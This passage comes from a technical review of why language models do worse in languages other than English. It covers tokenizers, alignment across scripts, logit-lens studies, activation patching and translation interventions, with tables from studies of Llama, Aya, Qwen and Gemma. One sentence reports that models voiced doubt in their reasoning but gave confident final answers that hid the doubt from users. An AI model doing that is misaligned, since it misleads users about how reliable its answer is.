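Hämmerl and colleagues tested this with three kinds of tokenizer on small encoder models, which represent text but don't generate it. Alignability generally predicted transfer between languages better than shared tokens did, especially on tasks that label individual words. It also better predicted how well the models' representations aligned when the languages used different scripts, but shared tokens were a better predictor when the script was the same. A cruder measure of alignability, the share of tokens with exactly one counterpart, predicted little.

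The amount of training text could explain some of this. The correlation between transfer from English and the amount of training text in the other language was 0.80 to 0.87 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.26 to 0.54 on the three word-labelling tasks. The lower correlations mean that other factors may also affect transfer, but they don't show that alignability is one of them.

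Among decoder models, which generate text, alignability predicted alignment better than shared tokens did in Mistral 7B, but shared tokens were the better predictor in Aya 23 and Llama 3. The researchers used states from the last layer, where alignment is often poor, and found few correct translations with Mistral and Llama. Al Ali and colleagues' tokenizer-based score also often did poorly on newer decoder models.

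*Alignment without Transfer* provides stronger evidence of causation because its billion-parameter models differ only in their tokenizers. Each tokenizer had 64,000 tokens shared among 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages, so the language paired with English got more tokens when the tokenizer covered fewer languages. Giving that language more tokens generally increased alignment in the first half of the model. The English–German model first matched at least 90% of sentences at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. In the second half, alignment was high with every tokenizer. In languages with plenty of text, poor tokenization therefore seems to delay alignment to later layers more than prevent it.

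The researchers also checked whether the two languages used the same neurons for the same fact. They switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured the damage to the answer in the other. They then divided this by the damage from switching off the other language's own most important neurons. After they subtracted the effect of neurons for unrelated facts, the ratio was higher with the two-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one for Arabic (0.33 versus 0.10) and French (0.56 versus 0.34), but almost the same for Chinese. Tokenization can therefore weaken alignment, but as the previous section described, a better tokenizer did not clearly make English training text more useful for the other language.

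### Languages in different scripts

Two languages written in different scripts share few or no tokens. Their representations can still be similar, since even Amharic, which has its own script, showed some alignment with English in separately trained models. But a difference in script may make it harder for a model to use what it learned in one script to answer a question in another.

In *Alignment without Transfer*, adding English text helped the model predict French, made little difference in German and hurt in Arabic and Chinese. The languages ranked in the same order with all four tokenizers, so giving Arabic and Chinese a fair share of the vocabulary did not remove their disadvantage. But the comparison included only two languages in Latin script and two in other scripts, so the cause could be something other than script.

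Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, trained models on eight languages written in their original scripts, in Latin letters (romanization) or in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which represents sounds. They then trained and tested the models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, including in languages absent from the original training. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100, for their largest models.

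| Language | Original script | Phonetic | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Hindi | 76.6 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| Urdu | 71.4 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| French (new) | 72.3 | 69.1 | 78.3 |
| Arabic (new) | 65.6 | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| Bengali (new) | 66.2 | 71.5 | 75.6 |

Romanization helped in all six languages, and most in Bengali, whose script the original model had never learned. But scores rose even for English, whose text did not change, and French, which lost only its accents, so part of the benefit must come from something other than removing the tested language's script barrier. Perhaps the tokenizer had more room for useful tokens because it no longer had to cover six scripts. Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam also took about three times as many tokens in their original scripts as in romanized form.

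Zhang and colleagues did not measure alignment, but they note that the improvements did not track the number of shared tokens. When they romanized only the text for the final task, using a model trained on the original scripts, the average score over the eight original languages fell from 79.7 to 70.4. Romanization can also discard information. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of conversion between scripts, gives examples of words that have several possible spellings after conversion and are difficult to convert back.

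Script also matters in larger, more recent models. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, compared questions in the language where the knowledge originates with the same questions in other languages. After controlling for question difficulty and how well the model reads each language, they found no significant gap between languages with the same script, but accuracy was 13% lower when the scripts differed.

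Bandarkar and colleagues controlled for reading ability, so a general weakness in the language is an unlikely explanation. Names seem to be part of the problem. Чехов, for example, is *Chekhov* in English, *Tchekhov* in French and *Tschechow* in German. When they started the model's English reasoning with the name in its original script, accuracy improved disproportionately on questions that crossed scripts. This is some of the better evidence for the mediator account, because the model has the knowledge but fails to connect it with the name in the question.

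*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found a similar limit on transfer from English to Persian. The researchers removed selected facts from Persian text, continued a model's training on the rest, and tested those facts in Persian. After they also removed clues that made the answers easy to guess, the model could recall in Persian only a small fraction of what it had learned in English, mostly general facts about subjects common in English text. They suggest that the different script is one reason but have not yet tested this.

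### Hard languages or poor design choices

Shani and colleagues reviewed this research in January 2026 and concluded that gaps between languages come mostly from how developers build and train models, and rarely from inherent difficulty in the languages. They argue that the effect of morphology depends on the rest of the system, so the same feature can hurt performance with one tokenizer and barely affect it with another. They cite a 2018 study of 21 languages in which the link between complex morphology and poor performance largely disappeared when the researchers replaced words with their dictionary forms.

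The review also relies on Arnett and Bergen's results, so Poelman and colleagues' objections weaken that part of its case. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence may underrepresent truly low-resource languages, where inconsistent spelling and very small text collections could produce different patterns.

If design choices cause the gap, better ones should narrow it. Altıntaş and Raffel built a separate tokenizer of 8,000 tokens for each of 21 languages and combined them into a vocabulary of about 120,000. They used it to train a billion-parameter model, which they compared with one that used the Llama 3 tokenizer and had the same data and computing budget. Their model did better in 18 of the languages, with the largest gains in languages such as Farsi, Chinese, Japanese, Turkish and Vietnamese, and it did no worse in English. But a single tokenizer built from the same 21 languages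 also beat Llama's in most of them, so part of the gain came from building the tokenizer on text in those languages.

They also tried a model that reads raw bytes instead of using a learned tokenizer. The task was to add numbers written as words, which Hungarian and Italian combine into long compounds. The byte model did much better than shared tokenizers in several such languages, and separate tokenizers matched or beat the byte model. Reading bytes doesn't remove the byte premium, though. Shani and colleagues point out that languages with multi-byte scripts still have longer sequences.

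Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 54 tokenizers and 31 languages, in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. Performance depended more on the tokenizer in languages with less training text (rank correlation −0.52), and leaving a language out when building the tokenizer made predictions worse in every case. Tokenizers that needed fewer tokens for a language also tended to give better predictions. But this relationship mostly disappeared when Meister and colleagues accounted for how much text each model was trained on, because a fixed number of training tokens includes more text when each token covers more of it.

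Giving low-resource languages a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer made predictions in those languages worse. Tamil, which had among the least training text, received the largest share and worsened the most. The decline was about half as large when the model never saw the same text twice. Meister and colleagues suspect that there was too little Tamil text for the model to learn what the additional tokens mean. This would also explain why a larger share of the vocabulary helped in *Alignment without Transfer*, where every language had plenty of text. A better tokenizer can help a model use the available text, but it can't fully make up for a shortage of text.

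## Where errors appear in the layers of a model

Weak alignment could explain why a model misreads a Swahili question or fails to find an answer that it learned in English, but it would not explain why a model finds the right answer and then produces the wrong Swahili word. To tell these failures apart, researchers examine the hidden states layer by layer, most often with the logit lens.

### How the logit lens works

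The logit lens applies a model's last step, which normally turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, to an earlier state. This works because hidden states have the same length at every layer. The model stores an output vector for every token, and the token's score is the sum of the products of matching entries in that vector and the state:

pⱼ = softmax(U × norm(hⱼ))

Here hⱼ is the state at layer j for the last token of the prompt, norm rescales it, and U contains all the output vectors. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the final values add up to 1.

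Suppose the prompt is "Moyo husukuma" ("The heart pumps") and the vocabulary contains only *blood*, *damu* (Swahili for "blood") and *chair*. At layer 20, the state gives them scores of 3, 1 and 0, or probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. At the last layer, the scores are 2, 5 and 0, which gives *damu* a probability of 95%. We would conclude that the model had the right concept by layer 20, in a form closer to the English word, and that later layers turned it into Swahili.

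### English in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave *fleur*, so the correct continuation was 花 ("flower"). The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly.

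In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word then dominated until about layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten. The two smaller versions of Llama 2 went through the same phases.

Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. This is a more careful claim than saying that the model translates everything into English and back. They measured how close the hidden states lie to the output vectors, relative to how close those vectors lie to each other. The result was only about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of what a middle-layer state contains has no direct effect on the next token.

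Later studies found less English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same hidden states in three ways. The ordinary logit lens showed the most English. A "tuned" lens, which is trained to convert each layer's states into the last layer's format, gave more weight to the languages of the task, as did a method that compares a state with typical states for text in each language. English was also more prominent relative to those languages in Llama 2 than in the more multilingual Aya-23 and Apertus.

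We can't tell which of the three methods is right, because there is no independent record of which language a hidden state is "in". The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final answer, so it could miss a real intermediate step in English. But how much English researchers find clearly depends on the model and the method.

The ordinary lens probably exaggerates the role of English, because it can only show a concept as a token. *Heart* is one token, while a rarer Swahili word might appear only as a first fragment that could begin many other words. Even if a state were equally close to the meaning in both languages, the English word would be easier to detect. Wendler and colleagues' results hint at this. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English word, but the probabilities of the French, German and Russian words rose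 later. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

The lens is also unreliable in early layers, where states are not yet in a format that the output step can use. The state at layer 10 may contain the meaning of the sentence even if the lens shows no sensible word there.

Methods that don't read hidden states through the vocabulary also support the view that middle layers are shared across languages and final layers are language-specific. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) located the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to find opposites in several languages. Neurons for the concept were in the early and middle layers, while neurons for the language were most common in the last layers. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (He, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden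 states for seven languages were mixed together at layer 24 of Gemma 3 12B but formed separate clusters at layer 48, the last layer.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied states between runs and found a slightly different order in three models. A preference for English output appeared first, the content one layer later, and the target language later still. Some of the English in the middle layers may therefore be a default choice of output language, unrelated to the content.

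### Concepts that a model finds but can't express

If a model's late layers have to turn a concept into a word, that step can fail. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that failures at this step cause a large share of models' errors when they write in low-resource languages. They asked Aya-23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, always in English, to translate 400 common words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs).

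They used the logit lens to read the last ten layers. A concept counted as found if any layer before the last produced a correct word for it in any language except the source language. The final answer had to be correct in the target language. Each of these two results is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and their difference is the translation loss:

translation loss = best earlier layer − final answer

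The table shows an invented example for translation from Spanish into Swahili.

| Spanish word | Correct answer | Best earlier layer | Final answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *corazón* (heart) | *moyo* | *heart* (1) | *moyo* (1) | 0 |
| *sangre* (blood) | *damu* | *blood* (1) | *damu* (1) | 0 |
| *hígado* (liver) | *ini* | *liver* (1) | *moyo* (0) | 1 |
| *hueso* (bone) | *mfupa* | *os*, French for bone (1) | *nyama* (0) | 1 |
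| *páncreas* (pancreas) | *kongosho* | nothing correct (0) | *tumbo* (0) | 0 |

The model had found the concept in two of its three errors, so translation loss accounts for those two. In the third, *páncreas*, it never found the concept.

In the real experiment, translation loss accounted for more than half of the errors in 65% of language pairs with Aya-23 and 78% with Llama 3.1. It reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi with Llama 3.1. But the source language made a large difference, as these averages over all target languages show:

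| Source language | Concept found, Aya-23 | Errors due to translation loss, Aya-23 | Errors due to translation loss, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya-23 does not officially support Telugu, and it found the right concept for only a quarter of the Telugu words. Most of its errors therefore came before the output stage, even when the target was a language it writes well, such as French. For one Telugu word, borrowed from the English *cliff*, a late layer produced *clic*. Weak alignment of the input could plausibly explain errors like this.

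The intermediate answers were often not in English. Only 30.7% of the correct ones in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama 3.1 were in English, and most of the others were in high-resource languages. In a translation from Hindi to Turkish, a layer near the end of the model produced the Korean word for *animal* with a Turkish plural ending. When the Spanish word for *slow* was being translated into Uzbek, the lens showed a Vietnamese word.

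The test probably overstates how often the output stage causes errors, especially in low-resource languages. An earlier layer counted as correct if it produced a correct word in any of 35 languages, while the final answer had to match a list for one language. These lists came from Google Translate and contained an average of 7.5 accepted words per concept in English, but 1.4 in Catalan, 1.1 in Nepali and 1 in Amharic. If a model answered with a correct Nepali synonym that was not on the list, the test counted it as a translation loss. This may help explain why Aya-23's highest share of translation loss, 82.3%, was between Spanish and Catalan, which are closely related.

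The two stages are not fully separate. Given Spanish words, Aya-23 found the concept 32.9 percentage points less often when the target language was Amharic than when it was English. The Amharic target seems to have interfered with processing before the last layers.

Bafna and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on four language pairs. It found concepts about as often as the smaller version but more often expressed them correctly. Translation loss still accounted for a large share of its errors.

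Translation scores for whole sentences also suggest that writing a language is harder for models than reading it. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23 8B on translation between 24 languages. The variance in average scores was 9.3 times as large across target languages as across source languages in Llama 3.1, and 3.9 times as large in Aya-23. They warn that some of this difference might come from their measure, which counts matching strings of words and may not treat all target languages equally.

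An output error can therefore occur even when the model has aligned the concept well. If the Spanish word *hígado* already leads to the concept of a liver, moving its middle-layer state closer to the English word's won't teach the model to write *ini* in Swahili. The separate-faults account fits such errors best, although scarce Swahili text may be why the model never learned the word.

Failures at the output stage can't explain most of the gap on multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to produce a letter. They also can't explain why a small model did little better than guessing when its evidence was in Tigrinya, since it only had to choose one of three verdicts. The causes of those results must lie in how the model processes the question or finds the answer.

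### Facts that a model recalls in only some languages

Factual questions are a harder test than word translation, because the prompt doesn't contain the concept the model has to express. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay et al., 2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. Models often gave the right answer in one language and the wrong one in another.

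In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) traced some of these errors to the last layers. When they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the middle layers favoured *Ottawa*, in English, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Across questions that Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 560M answered correctly in English but not in another language, the correct answer rose, on average, towards the top of the ranking of possible answers in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it in the last layers.

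In the middle layers, Llama 2 produced mostly English, while BLOOM, whose training text was only 31.3% English, produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and similar languages. Both models lost correct answers in the last layers, so this loss doesn't depend on the middle layers using mostly English.

To test whether the last layers cause errors, Wang and colleagues bypassed them with a linear conversion, fitted separately for each language on 25 correctly answered questions for each type of fact. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The last layers therefore cause some errors, but bypassing them removed only about 15% of errors.

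Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted how often this happens, and found that most errors occur earlier. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for facts such as the main religion of Thailand in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Out of every 100 questions:

- The model answered about 21 correctly.
- In about 17, the correct English answer came top around layer 21, but the final answer was wrong.
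- In about 62, the final answer was wrong and the correct English answer never came top.

So only 21.7% of the errors were clear failures of the output stage. Wang and colleagues looked only at questions the model could answer in English, while Lu and colleagues' 62 probably include facts that such a small model can't recall in any language. The lens could also miss a correct answer that the model represents in a form unlike the English word.

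The 17 output failures were not due to a lack of vocabulary. The model got 56.1% of the answers right when Lu and colleagues asked it to translate them from English. They also took the average difference between its hidden states during translation and during factual recall, and added it to the hidden state at layer 21. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model turned into correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. The gains were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

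Lu and colleagues also found a reason for some of the earlier failures. Before a model retrieves an answer, the lens often shows the type of fact the question is about, such as *religion*. At layer 16, the word for the fact type ranked first for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states on prompts that contained five solved examples and added this average to an early layer. Together with the translation adjustment, this raised accuracy by 19 points on average.

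The averaged state combined ten types of fact and several languages, so it could hardly have supplied the answers. The model must have stored many of these facts and failed to retrieve them, as the mediator account predicts. However, putting the five solved examples in the prompt worked even better. Some of the failures may have occurred because a small model failed to identify the task from the question alone, which is a different problem from placing *Thailand* in the wrong part of the shared space. All five languages also have plenty of text, so the proportions could be quite different in Swahili or Yoruba.

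### Larger models and language-specific states

One might expect larger models to share more between languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found the opposite in the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which they tested at sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in many languages and used the logit lens to compare two versions of the answer options at each layer:

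log [p(options in the question's language) / p(the same options in English)]

The value is negative when the state is closer to English and positive when it is closer to the language of the question. It was negative in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but positive from layer 22 onwards in Gemma 2 27B. The larger Qwen models also relied more on the language of the question than the smallest one.

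The larger models were more accurate overall, but their answers were not much more consistent across languages. Within a model, languages with higher values tended to have lower accuracy and less consistent answers. The correlation between this value and accuracy was −0.9 in all three Qwen models on a test of common sense in 10 languages. On a reading comprehension test in 122 languages, the value's correlation with consistency was −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model but zero in the largest. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models lose less from separate processing because they have room to store knowledge in each language.

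Yoruba gained little from the increase in model size. In Gemma 2 9B, Yoruba hidden states stayed apart from those of other languages even in the middle layers. Little of what larger models could answer in other languages carried over to Yoruba. Making hidden states more like English ones improved small models more than large ones, which is consistent with small models depending more on the shared representation.

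Tokenization might account for some of the negative correlations. Most answer options are several tokens long, and once a model has the first piece of a word, the remaining pieces are easy to predict. This could raise the average probability per token in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces, and models often do worst in those languages.

In more recent studies, larger models don't always separate languages more. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared how models represent Serbian in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The 27-billion-parameter model distinguished paraphrases from unrelated sentences almost equally well in English and in both Serbian scripts. Because the study tested two scripts for one language, it provides less evidence about languages with different words and grammar.

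*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the components that models use for subject–verb agreement in different languages. In some model families, larger models shared more of these components across languages, while in others size made little difference. Languages on which models were about equally accurate could still differ noticeably in how much of this processing they shared.

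## Experiments that replace or repair the model's reading of the input

The logit lens shows what a model may be computing, but researchers have to intervene to show that a particular hidden state causes a wrong answer. If a model gets a Swahili question wrong because it misreads the question, a better reading should lead to the right answer without any extra Swahili text. Researchers have supplied better readings by copying hidden states from English runs, transforming hidden states mathematically, or adding English translations to the model's input or reasoning.

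### Comparing questions within one language

Ravisankar and colleagues first tested, without any intervention, whether models align the questions they answer correctly better than the ones they answer incorrectly. They compared questions within a single language to hold the amount of training text fixed.

MEXA scores a whole language, so they needed a score for single questions. Their Discriminative Alignment Index, or DALI, works on questions with a fixed set of options. Suppose the question is which ending fits "I am a cat", and the options are "Meow!" and "Woof!". The French version is "Je suis un chat", with "Miaou!" and "Ouaf!". The researchers run each combination of premise and ending through the model and compare the hidden states at the last token. The cosines here are invented:

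| | Je suis un chat. Miaou! | Je suis un chat. Ouaf! |
|---|---|---|
| I am a cat. Meow! | **0.90** | 0.86 |
| I am a cat. Woof! | 0.84 | **0.88** |

DALI is 1 if both true translations (in bold) have higher cosines than both mismatched pairs, as they do here, and 0 otherwise. With only two mismatched pairs, a question can easily pass by luck. A stricter version also requires both translations to have higher cosines than the two endings in the same language have with each other. If the two English texts had a cosine of 0.93, which is plausible because they differ by one word, this question would fail the stricter version. On a Hindi story-completion test, 92.9% of questions passed the ordinary version at layer 14 and 64.9% passed the stricter one.

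Ravisankar and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and split them by whether it also answered them correctly in another language. They measured alignment on three tests with three scores, the two versions of DALI and the MEXA criterion applied to each test's own texts. In 30 of the 33 comparisons, the model aligned a larger share of the questions it got right in both languages than of those it got right only in English. But the median difference was only 3.9 percentage points, and only 8 of the 33 differences were statistically significant, five of them in Hindi.

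Eight significant results are more than the one or two likely by chance, although the comparisons overlap because they reuse the same questions. The total amount of text in a language can't explain the differences, but the amount of text about a particular subject still could. A model trained on very little text containing a rare word such as *kongosho* might align the question poorly and also get it wrong for a reason other than poor alignment.

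### Copying English states into failed runs

The same researchers then used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. They rewrote the questions as multiple choice so that the prompts ended with the same tokens in every language, which let them copy a state from one run to the same position in another. The model answered 723 of Belebele's 900 questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. It got 148 right in English but wrong in Italian. For each of these 148, the researchers copied the English state at one layer and one token into the Italian run, then ran the later layers.

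At the next-to-last token of the prompt, copying early-layer states from the English run into the Italian run changed few answers. At layer 14 of 32, copying the state corrected 102 of the 148 answers (68.9%). The effect then faded, because the Italian run had already computed its answer by the later layers. At the last token, copying began to work around layer 16 and corrected nearly every answer by the last layer. That last result is trivial, since copying the final state just replaces the Italian output with the English one.

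The control states, which came from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter, also corrected many answers. Of the 148 errors, 61 (41.2%) were corrected only by states from the matching English question, so the other 41 of the 102 corrections didn't depend on the question's content. Other languages showed a similar pattern. In French, the matching states also made the model more confident in its corrected answers than the control states did.

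Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is the main reason for errors in languages other than English, which seems too strong to me. The 61 corrections are a large effect for a change to a single hidden state, but they are only 22% of the model's 276 errors in Italian. The model also got 128 of the 276 questions wrong in English, so those had no correct English run to copy from.

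### What a copied state contains

A deeper problem is that the researchers chose questions the model had already answered correctly in English. By layer 14 of the English run, the model may have represented the passage's meaning, found the answer, or both. The control rules out the answer's letter as an explanation for the 61 corrections, but not the answer's content. If the passage says that people fence in duels, the copied state might contain the idea of a duel, and the later layers would only need to match it to one of the Italian options. The model would then answer correctly without ever forming a good representation of the Italian passage.

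Newer results from Qian and Scherrer suggest that this happens. They used Gemma 3 4B and Belebele questions that the model generally answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. They copied the state at the last token from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 22% when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying in the state from a different question, or the average state over many questions, left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

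The patched run gave the same answer as the successful run 80% of the time but was correct only 71% of the time, so both runs gave the same wrong answer in at least 9% of cases. The successful run was wrong in only 13% of cases, which means the patched run reproduced at least two thirds of its mistakes. A rate this high looks more like the result of copying the answer itself than of copying a better understanding of the passage, although the latter could also reproduce some mistakes on hard questions.

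Some of the 148 Italian errors may also be due to chance. The model answered 49 questions correctly in Italian but incorrectly in English. Copying Italian states into those English runs would probably correct some of the answers, and nobody would conclude that the model reads English badly. Ravisankar and colleagues didn't report this reverse experiment, which would help to show how many corrections come from copying states from any run that happened to be right.

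Finally, they patched only languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports: French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. None of these is as short of text as Swahili or Yoruba. Patching might correct more errors in a language the model has hardly learned, because the model misreads more questions. But we would learn even less about the cause, because the English state would replace nearly everything the model had failed to do.

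Still, the experiment shows that the later layers of an Italian run can produce the right answer from an English state. The 61 corrected errors therefore arose earlier, while the model was reading the passage or working out the answer. This fits the mediator account.

### Adding an English translation to the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can intervene on text, which is easier to interpret than a hidden state. These models tend to reason in English even when the question is in another language. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the process into three stages. The model has to understand the question, often by translating it in its reasoning, then solve it in English, and then write the answer in the user's language.

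They give an example of how the first stage fails. A Korean question asks how much shorter a candle gets between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. if it melts by 2 centimeters every hour. The answer is 8 centimeters. Qwen3-1.7B misread "candle" as "matchstick" and "every hour" as "every minute", then correctly multiplied 240 minutes by 2 to get 480 centimeters. Its output included a comment that 480 seemed like a lot and that it might have misunderstood the question.

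To measure how much misreading the question matters, Kang and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a sentence introducing its understanding of the question, followed by the dataset's English version. The original question stayed in the prompt. To measure failures in writing the answer, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response, in case the model had solved the problem but reported the answer wrongly.

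Qwen3-4B's score on school-level mathematics rose from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu when its reasoning included the English version of each problem. It scored 96.5% in English without help.

The two changes can overlap, so the measured effect of each could depend on which one comes first. Kang and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, which averages over both orders. Let S₀ be the score without help, S_U the score with the English version, S_T the score when they take the answer from the reasoning, and S_UT the score with both. For Swahili, these are 29.3, 88.0, 31.7 and 90.1. The contributions are:

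understanding = ½ × [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)] = ½ × [58.7 + 58.4] = 58.55

writing = ½ × [(S_T − S₀) + (S_UT − S_U)] = ½ × [2.4 + 2.1] = 2.25

The gap between English and Swahili is 96.5 − 29.3, or 67.2 points. Subtracting the two contributions leaves 6.4 points, which Kang and colleagues assign to reasoning. Understanding therefore accounts for 87% of the gap. The same calculation gives quite different results for some other languages:

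| Language | Gap to English | Understanding | Writing | Reasoning (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 67.2 | 58.55 | 2.25 | 6.40 |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 18.10 | 1.30 | 7.20 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 11.35 | 0 | 1.95 |
| German | 8.5 | 1.85 | 0 | 6.65 |

The "reasoning" column includes everything the two changes didn't fix. Asking a question in German first probably doesn't make a model reason worse in English, so mistakes in the German test questions might explain part of that gap. The conclusion that understanding matters most is fairly secure for the languages with large gaps. It also held for STEM questions and harder mathematics, where the English version raised Swahili scores by about 20 points in both cases.

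Larger models needed less help. These are the scores on school-level mathematics:

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili, with English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 7.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 61.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2% | 73.3% | 92.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 78.7% | 88.8% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model could solve most of these problems but could hardly read them in Swahili. Across five models and ten languages, a model's accuracy relative to its best language correlated at 0.95 with how well it translated from that language into English. The amount of training text in each language could explain both, as with other correlations across languages. The intervention is better evidence because it changes the model's reading of the question without changing the model.

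Giving the model the question in English is also a blunt intervention. The model can then ignore the Swahili, so its score should approach its English score. Still, the result shows that little else was limiting performance. Once the model had the question in English, it didn't need better Swahili tokens, more Swahili facts or a better way of writing Swahili to solve these problems.

### Translating only the questions a model misreads

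If a model often misreads questions, a practical remedy is to translate them. Translating every question takes time and money, so Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's final hidden state whether it had misunderstood the question. They counted a question as misunderstood if the model answered it wrongly from the original alone but correctly when given the English version. When the classifier predicted a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translated the question and the model tried again.

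This selective translation, applied to only about 20% of the questions, raised Qwen3-4B's average score on school-level mathematics from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% it reached when GPT-4.1 translated every question. But the average covers ten languages, most of which the model already read well, and Swahili alone accounted for three quarters of the improvement. The classifier sent 86.4% of the Swahili questions to the translator, and the Swahili score rose from 29.3% to 81.3%. On STEM questions, the average across languages rose only from 72.7% to 74.3%.

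Selective translation therefore avoids unnecessary translation in languages like Spanish. In Swahili, it mostly means translating everything with a stronger model that already reads Swahili, an option that isn't available for languages that no model reads well.

The classifier may also mistake a hard question for a misunderstood one. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applied it to competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, and it flagged 63.5% of the *English* questions for translation into English. Since those questions needed no translation, the model was presumably struggling with the mathematics, and its hidden states looked similar to those of a model that had misread the question.

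Kang and Kim instead trained the model to call a translator while reasoning. For each training question, they drew four answers without a translation and four with one, and counted translation as useful if it raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They rewarded the model for correct answers, with a small bonus or penalty depending on whether a call to the translator was useful. Qwen3-4B scored 8.4 points higher on average than it did after similar training without a translator. It rarely called the translator in languages such as English and Korean but often called it in low-resource ones, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not used in this training.

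In the same study, models that misread a question often wrote in their reasoning that its meaning was unclear, but then gave a confident final answer. A user who sees only the answer would not know about that doubt.

### Misplaced meanings and unknown words

These results do not show that weak alignment causes models to misread Swahili. Kang and colleagues did not compare hidden states across languages. If a model fails on "Kongosho hutengeneza insulini", it may have learned what *kongosho* means but represent the sentence too far from its English translation, or it may never have learned the word. The alignment score would be low in both cases, and translating the sentence into English would fix both failures. Better alignment could help only in the first case, because a model that has never learned the word needs more Swahili text or a dictionary.

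A method called INCLINE comes closer to testing the first possibility, because it changes hidden states without supplying a translation of the question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, took 500 pairs of parallel sentences and recorded the model's state at the last token of each. For every layer, they then calculated the matrix W that best converts the Swahili states s into the English states e:

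W = the matrix that minimises Σ |W sᵢ − eᵢ|²

The idea came from work that rotates the word representations of one language onto another's, though W can also stretch and squash the space. When the model reads a new Swahili question, INCLINE adds the converted state to the original one at the last token:

new state = s + α × W s

The number α sets the strength and ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers chose it for each language and task using a separate set of questions. The table gives the results for Swahili. The first two tests have two answer options and used the model BLOOMZ, while the mathematics test used a version of Llama 2.

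| Test | No change | INCLINE | Question translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings (guessing: 50%) | 50.5% | 59.7% | 77.0% |
| Causes and effects (guessing: 50%) | 55.2% | 59.8% | 76.2% |
| Mathematics | 34.8% | 38.0% | 45.6% |

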